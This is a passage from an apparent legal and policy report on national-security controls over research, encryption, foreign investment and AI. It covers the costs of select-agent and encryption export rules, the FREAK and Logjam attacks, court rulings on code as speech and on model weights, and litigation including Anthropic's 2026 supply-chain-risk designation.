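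The rules probably don't explain all of that. The Bush administration was also increasing biodefence funding, and a field that suddenly receives much more money usually produces fewer papers per dollar for a while. New laboratories take years to build, and some projects that win grants in a boom would not have won them before. *Klebsiella* is an imperfect comparison because it was not a target of that funding.

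Still, the rules would be costly even if they caused only a modest share of the fall. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on anthrax research and get 300 papers. At the earlier rate those papers would have cost about $18 million, so the extra cost is about $82 million. If the rules caused only a fifth of that extra cost, they would add another $16 million a year for anthrax alone, as much as CDC's entire estimate.

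Interviews suggest how the rules could have this effect. Scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork made some projects take twice as long and that research money was going to guards and cameras (Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Laboratories had to record precise volumes even when moving a sample from one container to another in the same room. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said a new worker needed six to nine months to get into a containment laboratory, compared with about one month in 1998. Some of that delay came from the Army's own stricter rules.

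Hensley also described a harm that no American estimate would include. Other countries had copied the American rules and become reluctant to share samples. After a US soldier died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, her laboratory had spent nine months trying to get the virus from a German institute. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited work between American and foreign scientists, but her team's data are more mixed. Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola and decreased for the anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. The decrease is odd because the rules applied least to that research.

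### Estimates of lost encryption sales

The government's early work on encryption focused on foreign competition. The market study that Commerce and the NSA released in January 1996 found no comparable general-purpose software abroad, which suggested that American companies were losing few sales to foreign rivals. But the study could not measure the sales they lost when foreign customers who couldn't get strong encryption from an American supplier went without it.

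The National Research Council's committee considered both costs and benefits a few months later, without putting a dollar value on either. Most of its members had security clearances and received classified briefings, yet the committee concluded that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably well using public information. It recommended making products with 56-bit encryption easy to export. At the end of 1996 the government went part of the way by allowing exports of 56-bit products for two years, but Clinton's finding on foreign availability ruled out the kind of public debate the committee thought possible.

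Industry supplied the most alarming numbers. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies including IBM and AT&T, predicted that export controls would cost American companies up to $60 billion in 2000, or 30 per cent of the $200 billion in computer system sales they expected that year. The group assumed that customers who could not get the encryption they wanted might buy the whole computer system elsewhere. Some surely would have, but 30 per cent seems high when few people abroad used encryption at all.

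In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research organisation, published what its main author described as the first systematic estimate of the loss from outside the industry. News reports of it gave very different totals. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) said the loss could reach $96 billion over five years, or $140 billion with the cost of a system for storing keys. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998), a summary of another newspaper's report, gave a figure of at least $35 billion. The $35 billion and $96 billion figures may be the two ends of one five-year range, which would mean between $7 billion and about $19 billion a year.

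Figures for lost sales also overstate the harm to the economy. If an American company loses a $100 sale, the programmers who would have done the work can usually make something else. If that is worth $90, the country has lost $10. The Congressional Research Service made this point about export controls in general and cited estimates that all American controls together caused a loss of between $500 million and $14 billion. The institute's highest estimate for encryption alone exceeds $14 billion, which suggests that the choice of measure greatly affects the result. Some economists would add an effect on long-run growth, though that is much harder to estimate.

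In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count is weak evidence of how many people bought the products or how good they were. But it made it hard to argue that refusing a licence to an American company would keep strong encryption from a determined foreign buyer.

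Commerce removed most of the controls seven months later. The count and the loss estimates gave opponents of the controls arguments to use, but the government was already relaxing them and had other reasons to do so. None of these studies estimated the value of the intelligence that the controls preserved. A break-even calculation would have been possible. If the controls cost $1 billion a year, for example, officials would have had to judge whether the messages they could still read were worth that much. Only intelligence officials could have made that judgement, and they had no reason to publish it.

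### FREAK and Logjam

In 2015 researchers discovered a harm that none of these estimates had included. To comply with the old export rules, programmers had given web software a weak "export" encryption mode alongside the normal one. Many left the weak mode in place after 2000, when the law no longer required it, and attackers could use it against anyone, including Americans.

The export mode used 512-bit public keys. These are much weaker than their length suggests, because an attacker can factor the large number inside the key instead of trying every possible key. By 2015, factoring one took several hours and about $100 of rented computing.

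The attack that researchers named FREAK, which they disclosed in March 2015, worked in four steps:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection. An attacker who controls the network, perhaps in a café, changes the request so that it asks for the export mode.
2. The website still supports that mode and replies with a 512-bit key.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it, but a bug in several widely used programs makes it accept.
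4. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter the traffic. Many websites kept using the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker who had factored it once could attack many visitors.

More than a third of the websites with secure connections were open to the attack when researchers disclosed it.

Logjam followed in May and exploited a different way of agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the design of the protocol, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. It affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable sites used the same 512-bit number, and after about a week of computing on that number, an attacker could break an individual connection in around a minute.

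The export rules were only partly to blame for this. Programmers had 15 years to remove the weak mode, and software companies fixed the flaws soon after learning of them. But an analyst in 1996 could have foreseen that exporters would have to build weakness into products that Americans also used, and that old software stays in use for a long time. The loss estimates covered foreign customers who would not buy the weaker product but left out the risk to everyone who used it.

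### Restricted Data and foreign investment

Congress defined Restricted Data in 1946, long before agencies had to estimate what their rules cost. Several later reviews considered whether the government keeps too much nuclear information secret. In 1995 a National Research Council committee advised the Department of Energy to build "high fences around narrow areas", which meant protecting the most dangerous information more strictly and releasing much of the rest. The department reviewed its classification policy in the same period and proposed releasing more. Both reviews compared risks with benefits subject by subject, but neither put a dollar value on the whole system.

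In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation. An ordinary regulation of similar size would need an estimate of its costs. The government's published estimate of its spending on secrecy reached about $18 billion in 2017. That figure covers all classified information, most of which has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and includes only direct spending on things such as guards, clearances and secure computers. It leaves out the cost of two teams doing the same research because neither is allowed to know about the other.

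The benefits are at least as hard to estimate. Withholding the graphite measurement from Germany may have been very valuable, but most of the secrets American physicists have kept are probably less so. An average over all Restricted Data would mean little, so reviewing each subject separately is probably the right method. But the Department of Energy carries out most of these reviews itself, and its officials face more blame for releasing a dangerous fact than for keeping a harmless one secret for decades.

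Treasury could have estimated the costs of foreign investment review in 2020, when it issued rules to carry out the 2018 reform. It published the proposed rules for comment, but treated them as exempt from Clinton's order on regulatory review because they concerned foreign affairs. It also relied on a 2018 agreement with OMB that excluded CFIUS rules from the usual White House review. Treasury estimated how many hours companies would spend on their filings, as the law on government paperwork requires, but it did not have to estimate how the reviews would affect investment.

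Paperwork probably costs companies less than delay. Treasury charges a fee of up to $300,000 for a full notice. If a purchase would add $60 million a year to the combined companies' profits, a 120-day wait costs them about $20 million, more than sixty times the highest fee. Deals that foreign buyers never attempt may cost even more, but they leave no record. An American owner may sell to a domestic bidder for less because the best foreign bidder stayed away. Part of the seller's loss is the American buyer's gain, so the country loses less than the difference in price.

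### Cost estimates in recent security rules

Two security rules from January 2025 came much closer to the ordinary process. In one, the Justice Department restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. It estimated the cost at about $459 million a year and argued that the benefits, which it did not express in money, justified it. It did not say how much damage it had in mind. If the data would let a foreign government do $10 billion of damage in a single episode, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of that by about 4.6 percentage points to justify its cost. If the damage were $100 billion, a reduction of about 0.46 points would be enough.

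The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles bans certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software from cars sold in the United States. Commerce asked for public comment twice before making the rule final, and prepared a regulatory impact analysis. It acted under emergency economic powers, so it could not use the exemption from public comment that covers the rules it writes under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The choice of statute therefore affected how much opportunity outsiders had to dispute the costs.

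Commerce used ECRA for its rules on AI chips. That Act does call for officials to consider economic effects when they use its special process to control an emerging technology, and Cremean has applied its three factors to AI. She concludes that controls on chips bring limited benefits even if officials run them efficiently, and that many controls on AI software would not work. Her assessment has no dollar figures, and other analysts could weigh the same factors differently. But it is the kind of argument the statute encourages, and Commerce could publish one with each rule.

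The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 shows one risk of acting first and taking comments later. Commerce issued it as an interim final rule and announced four months later that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Federal Register scheduled for publication on November 19. Commerce never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but it remained in the regulations, so for 22 months companies planning data centres abroad had to consider its worldwide licensing requirement.

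The November rule follows the same approach. It restricts foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, among others, and takes effect on the day of publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary lists the dangers the rule is meant to prevent, including new weapons and cyber-espionage, but gives no figure for the cost. To limit the burden, the bureau lets online shops and social media companies keep using the chips to recommend products and posts, because it does not see the same threat there. Other costs will be harder to avoid, since data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, including indirect owners. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. The public has 60 days to comment, so companies can submit cost figures only after the rule is in force.

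## Courts and the publication of dangerous information

Courts scrutinize a national-security control most closely when it is a prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that forbids publication before it happens. A prior restraint may keep the public from ever learning what the government suppressed, whereas punishing an author afterwards at least lets people read the work and lets a jury decide whether it broke the law. Courts therefore presume that a prior restraint violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and they require the government to justify it.

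### The test for stopping publication

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed an exception for security, accepting that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Forty years later, in *New York Times v. United States*, it showed how small that exception is. Two newspapers had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. The Nixon administration asked the courts to block publication, but the Supreme Court refused.

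The justices in the majority gave different reasons, and later judges have often relied on Justice Potter Stewart's. Judge Fletcher (1999) quoted him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, writing that the government must show that releasing the material will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Read literally, that standard excludes harm that is only possible or that depends on many other people's later decisions.

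The government can also restrain publication by requiring people to get a licence first. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required such a scheme to have three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to rule promptly, and the censor, not the applicant, must go to court and prove its case. Judges have since disagreed about whether every licensing scheme needs the third safeguard. These safeguards also don't settle what a censor may ban, since Maryland's censors had to prove that a film fell outside the First Amendment's protection.

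### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data, nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act.

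In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction barring the magazine from publishing Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb until a full trial. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. The magazine argued that Morland's facts were already public, but Warren found ideas in the article that he could not find elsewhere. Hans Bethe gave a statement to the same effect. *Scientific American* had cut material from Bethe's own article on the bomb in 1950 at the government's request.

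Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American test, so he considered delay valuable in itself.

Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers case did not protect the magazine. The Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old. The government had shown little harm from their release beyond embarrassment. Congress had passed no statute against publishing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act prohibited disclosing Restricted Data. He called the statute the most vital difference, but said he would have granted the injunction without it.

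His central argument was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

Because nobody can undo publication, Warren had good reason to issue a short order while both sides gathered evidence. But the disparity of risk is a poor reason for suppressing an article indefinitely, because it hardly depends on how likely the harm is. If the government claimed that an article had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a war that would kill a billion people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, more than enough to outweigh the value of most magazine articles. The government could therefore always win by describing a large enough disaster.

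Stewart's test is supposed to prevent this, but Warren's findings fit it badly. Warren wrote in his reasoning that the article "could possibly" help another country, yet his formal findings were that publication would cause direct and immediate damage.

Warren offered to appoint five mediators to settle which passages the magazine should cut, but the two sides did not agree. Other newspapers then published the information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* The injunction had delayed the article by about six months. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it binds no other judge. The case also showed that an injunction restrains the people in the lawsuit but not others who work out the same facts.

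### Lawsuits over encryption code

Philip Karn, the engineer who could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk of its programs, sued the State Department. A federal trial judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what State put on the Munitions List, so the judge would not consider whether the disk belonged there. He also rejected Karn's First Amendment claim, reasoning that the government was controlling what the disk could do and not the ideas on it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after President Clinton had moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, and the case never produced a lasting ruling.

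Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department's rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which convert an input into a short code that is impractical to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd, since Snuffle could turn such a function into an encryption system. The department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code, a set of instructions in English, or even his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

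In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely and to let colleagues test them. She held that Commerce's licensing scheme lacked the safeguards *Freedman* requires. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

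This decision is weak support for the idea that code is speech, though people often cite it for that. Fletcher called her holding narrow. She did not say that all software is expressive, and she expressly left open whether object code, the version a computer runs, is speech. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, so she had no reason to apply Stewart's test.

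The decision also has no binding force. The government asked the court to rehear the case that June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion on September 30 and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. Commerce relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

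*Junger v. Daley* is the better precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code (Martin, 2000). The court has not withdrawn that decision, which binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

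Martin's test is much easier for the government to meet than Stewart's. He called for intermediate scrutiny, under which officials must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly and materially, but not that publication would surely cause a disaster. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court because Commerce had just changed its rules, so it never decided whether the encryption controls were lawful.

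### Code as speech and code as a tool

The argument that publishing code is protected speech has five steps:

1. Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run.
2. They use it to convey ideas, often more precisely than they could in English.
3. The First Amendment protects ideas in specialised languages. Most people can't read a musical score or an equation either.
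4. A text does not lose this protection by also being useful.
5. So the government can't make programmers get a licence before publishing source code unless it meets the tests for a prior restraint.

Judges have disagreed most about whether it matters that published information can be put to use. Judge Nelson, dissenting in Bernstein's case, wrote that most people want encryption code to encrypt messages, not to discuss it. A few keystrokes turn the source code into a working program, and unlike a recipe, which a cook has to read, the program can be run by someone who doesn't understand the code.

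Fletcher replied that "one drop" of function could not remove speech's protection. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license what people say. AI tools that write programs from plain descriptions have since strengthened her point, because a machine could now also act on Bernstein's English instructions for Snuffle.

Her reply shows that usefulness alone can't remove protection, but not that the government must ignore what a program does. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, took a middle position in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which Judge Krause (2026) discusses in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The defendant had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can speak to each other through code,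 but it upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted its ability to unlock DVDs. This approach is the most convincing because it lets the government act against a dangerous tool, but requires a real justification when people also use the tool to explain something.

### Files for printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. In 2013 the State Department used the arms-export rules to make the company take the files down. Defense Distributed sued, and the department settled in 2018.

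The company's legal troubles continued in New Jersey, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The state's attorney general told the company that July to stop publishing the files for New Jersey residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or its parts, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered gun manufacturer.

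The company challenged the law and lost in February 2026 in the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Judge Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had listed many kinds of file, from plain text about assembly methods to designs ready for a printer, but had not given enough facts for the court to tell whether its code was expressive. It had declined the trial judge's invitation to add detail. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printed guns are speech or, if they are, whether New Jersey may ban them.

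The ruling improves technology companies' chances of claiming First Amendment protection for code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), but the result will depend on how expressive judges think the code is. The ruling also sets the Third Circuit apart from the Sixth. On Krause's reading, the Sixth Circuit in Junger's case required only that someone might use source code to express ideas, whereas the Third Circuit requires evidence that someone does or intends to.

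Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve this disagreement by deciding whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but filed its opposition on November 25 after the justices asked for a response. As of December 2, the Court had not decided whether to take the case, according to its docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

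### AI research papers and training code

A scientific paper about AI would have the strongest protection. Mark and Scher, who favour classifying dangerous AI research, accept that a classification scheme would be a prior restraint like the one in the Pentagon Papers case. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

That would be very hard for most papers. Suppose a paper describes a cheaper way to train a model. It leads to disaster only if someone trains a model with the method, the model turns out to be dangerous, and someone then misuses it or loses control of it. Each step takes time and might not happen. A paper that explained how to use an existing model to design a contagious virus would be much closer to Morland's article. In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists told Warren that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction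 that nobody should publish. But to block such a paper, the government would have to rely on a general danger to the country, because Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably also protects the algorithms used to train and run models. Engineers write this code in ordinary programming languages, discuss it with each other and learn much of it in graduate courses. *Junger* supports this view. Even under the Third Circuit's stricter approach, a researcher who posts training code so that others can check a result should be able to show an expressive use.

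A company that sends secret training code to its office abroad has a weaker claim, because it wants to use the code there and keep everyone else from reading it. Mark and Scher concede that restricting commercial code raises different concerns from restricting Bernstein's academic work.

### Model weights

Mark and Scher reach the opposite conclusion about weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Engineers don't discuss individual weights or use them to explain ideas to each other. Because the weights control what a machine does, Mark and Scher compare them to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in Bernstein's case.

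That comparison is weaker than they suggest. Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment protects object code when one programmer uses it to communicate with another.

A better argument is that no person writes the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) makes this point about copyright. Object code comes from text that a programmer wrote, while a training process produces the weights. The First Amendment may require more or less human control than copyright law does, a question the article leaves open. But weights are hard to describe as a text for people to read. At 5,000 numbers to a page, a trillion-weight model would fill 200 million pages, compared with fewer than four for Snuffle.

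Mark and Scher report the opposing view, without naming anyone who holds it, that nobody can separate what a language model does from what it expresses. Unlike the files for a printed gun, which produce a gun, a model's weights produce language, so a government that restricts them because it fears what the model will write begins to look like a censor.

Supporters of publishing weights could also point out that researchers release them so that others can repeat their experiments and study how a model works. Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile and test it. A university that published weights alongside a paper could give the Third Circuit the evidence of expressive use that Defense Distributed did not supply.

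But an object doesn't become speech because scientists learn from it. A biologist who sends a colleague a sample of plague bacteria also helps research, but nobody thinks the First Amendment lets her skip the government's approval. Mark and Scher are probably right about weights, though their conclusion is less certain than their reading of *Bernstein* implies. If a court disagreed with them, it would most likely follow *Junger* and *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny. The government could then restrict weights if it showed that what the model does poses a real danger.

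Courts would also consider the procedure. Mark and Scher see mandatory approval before a model's release as a licensing scheme, and they expect courts to allow such a scheme if it has proper safeguards, even if models are speech. Basing it on export controls would be risky because the Export Control Reform Act excludes ordinary court review, and Fletcher counted a similar exclusion against the encryption rules. Even under a new statute with short deadlines and prompt hearings, the government would need a sound reason to refuse permission.

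### Access to a hosted model

Most people use a frontier model over the internet, sending it questions and getting back answers without receiving its weights or code. Whether the First Amendment limits government control over that access depends partly on whether the answers are speech and, if so, whose speech they are.

Mark and Scher think that an AI model has no speech rights of its own but that a person who uses it to write something probably does, as an artist does when using a paintbrush. They acknowledge that a user has less control over a model than an artist has over a brush. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees with them in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*.

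Courts could avoid this dispute by considering the reader's rights. Mark and Scher cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who points out that the Supreme Court has protected the speech of foreign propagandists and of the dead because people benefit from hearing it. If that reasoning extends to AI, an American could object to losing access to a model even if nobody is speaking through it.

In June 2026, Commerce restricted access to two Anthropic models for foreigners only. In such a case, the developer would do better to claim that its own speech is at stake, since Fletcher held that people keep their right to speak when the audience is abroad. One company that sued over the restriction argued instead that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from controls under the president's emergency economic powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable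 an Export?* considers that description arguable. But Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption.

The strength of any such claim would also depend on what the model was doing. A rule that stopped a model from explaining nuclear physics would restrict what Americans can read, and courts would probably treat it with suspicion. A rule that stopped a model from breaking into other people's computers would be much easier to defend, because the model would be sending commands to a machine, and the Second Circuit held in *Corley* that such commands are never protected speech.

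## Courts and the limits of national-security discretion

Most companies that challenge a national-security control have lost a contract, a licence or a business they had bought. Free-speech law often gives them little help, because they aren't trying to publish anything. Their lawsuits raise three questions: whether a court may hear the case, whether the government followed a fair procedure, and whether the official stayed within the powers that Congress granted. A company can win on procedure and still lose its business, because judges who insist on a fair hearing often accept the government's view of the danger.

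### What survives when Congress bars review

The Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Section 721, the law governing foreign investment review, bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it. Both laws still leave room for some judicial review.

Constitutional claims are the hardest for Congress to keep out of court. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a technician after he disclosed that he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss any employee whenever he thought it advisable for the country, and the Supreme Court held that judges could not review that judgment. But the technician could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. Judges will not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress says so very clearly, partly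 because a statute that barred them might itself be unconstitutional.

A company can also argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers that Congress granted. Courts review this claim much more narrowly than an ordinary claim that an agency violated its statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such a claim succeeds only when an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute, so showing that the agency misread an unclear law is not enough.

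If Commerce refuses a company an export licence, the company can't argue in court that Commerce ignored its evidence or reached an unreasonable result. It could bring a First Amendment claim that Commerce refused the licence because the company's chief executive had criticized the president. It could also argue that Congress had expressly put the product outside Commerce's authority. The company that sued over Commerce's June 2026 restriction on two AI models faces the same limits.

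### Notice and the unclassified evidence

The leading case on fair procedure came from foreign investment review. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. CFIUS had not reviewed the purchase beforehand. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and the government did not show the company the evidence against it.

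In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that section 721's bar on judicial review did not stop Ralls from challenging the procedure. The government argued that Ralls had taken the risk by completing the purchase without asking the committee first. The court replied that Ralls owned the projects under state law from the day it completed the purchase, so the Constitution's guarantee of due process applied. Before the president took that property, the government had to give Ralls notice of the planned action, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut that evidence, but it could keep the classified evidence secret.

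The ruling required the government to disclose the unclassified material and consider Ralls's reply, but it didn't give Ralls its wind farms back. The president could still reach the same decision, and no court could review whether he was right. The two sides settled in 2015 on terms that let Ralls sell the projects. In 2018 Congress required all challenges to the committee's actions to be filed in the D.C. Circuit and kept the bar on reviewing the president's decisions.

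The procedural rule has spread beyond foreign investment. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied it to the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies" in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The Pentagon had listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, in January 2024. That October, it withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one. It did not show Hesai the evidence either time.

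Hesai relied on a doctrine called "stigma-plus" because it had no property at stake comparable to Ralls's wind farm. Under that doctrine, damage to a reputation triggers due process protections only if the government also takes away a legal right. Companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies can't compete for certain federal contracts. The Pentagon objected that Hesai had named no contract it wanted, but the court held that losing the right to compete was enough.

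The Pentagon's better argument was that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to the Chinese government, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court accepted that this risk could justify acting first and hearing the company later, but only if officials explained why it applied to that company. They had not done so for Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was on the list. The Pentagon also argued that its mistake was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered. The court refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference.

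Hesai won a new procedure, but the court left the company's listing in place while the Pentagon carries out that procedure. The Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June 2026. Four days before the Hesai ruling, DJI, the Chinese drone maker, lost a similar due process claim in the same court. DJI had argued only that the stigma shut it out of its line of business, whereas Hesai had pointed to the contracts it could no longer seek.

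### Deference on the danger itself

Judges are most reluctant to second-guess predictions about what a foreign power will do. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress feared that China could obtain data on the app's roughly 170 million American users. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to force it to hand over the data because China had better ways to spy. The Court gave substantial deference to the government's prediction and did not require proof that China had already taken the data.

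That is a sensible way to treat a prediction, because no one can prove it until the harm has happened. But *TikTok* is weaker support for a decision by one official. Congress had debated the danger and passed a statute about it, and the justices said they relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed. They also assumed that the First Amendment applied and checked whether the law met intermediate scrutiny, rather than simply accepting the government's word.

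Courts also defer less to officials on facts that a judge can check. DJI lost on due process but won on its claim that the listing was arbitrary, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. A week earlier, a trial judge in Washington had temporarily stopped the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company. The judge found factual flaws in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Because the APA applies to the Pentagon's list, both companies could argue that their listings were arbitrary, which an exporter challenging Commerce cannot do.

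### Holding the government to the statute's words

Courts defer to the government least on what a statute means, even when the case involves a plainly dangerous substance. In 2017 the FBI arrested William Gibbs, a Georgia man who had gone to a hospital and said he had been exposed to ricin, a poison made from castor beans. Prosecutors charged him with possessing a select agent without registering it.

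The criminal statute defined select agents by citing two sections of the health department's rules, 73.4 and 73.5. When the department issued its final rules in 2005, it moved the list that included ricin to section 73.3, but nobody updated the statute. In 2018 the judge in *United States v. Gibbs* dismissed the charge because the law as written no longer covered ricin, and held that only Congress could correct it. On that reading, the offence had not covered unregistered possession of Ebola for 13 years either.

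Because the health department's list defines the crime, a clerical change undid part of the criminal law until Congress corrected the section numbers in July 2019.

The earlier prosecution of Thomas Butler shows a different limit. Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing. The report set off a large FBI search. Butler then signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later retracted it. Prosecutors brought 69 charges against him, but the jury acquitted him of the most alarming, including lying to the FBI about the vials and smuggling plague samples into the country.

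The jury convicted Butler of 47 other charges. Most concerned payments for his clinical research, and three concerned a package of plague bacteria that he had sent to Tanzania without the required export licence. He received two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005. The shipping charges were much easier to prove than the smuggling and lying charges because prosecutors had to show how he had sent the package, but not that he meant harm or that anyone was in danger.

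Presidents' emergency powers have limits of the same kind. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, because the power it gives a president to "regulate" imports during an emergency does not include the power to tax them. The ruling shows that declaring an emergency doesn't give a president powers that the statute leaves out. It is unlikely to help someone challenge an export ban made under the same Act, because the Act expressly lets the president prohibit exports.

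### Two designations of one company

A dispute between the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the AI developer Anthropic raised all of these issues in 2026. The department was using Anthropic's Claude models under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

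On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The next week, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes enacted eight years apart.

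| | 10 U.S.C. 3252, first enacted for 2011 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, enacted in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Less intrusive measures | The Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
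| Notice to the company | The statute doesn't require it in advance | Required in advance, but an urgent security interest can delay it |
| Where to challenge it | A federal trial court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic therefore had to bring two lawsuits on opposite sides of the country over what was largely one decision.

### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under section 3252 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She read the definition as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code. A company that openly insists on a contract term might be a difficult supplier, but she saw nothing in its conduct to suggest it would secretly sabotage its product.

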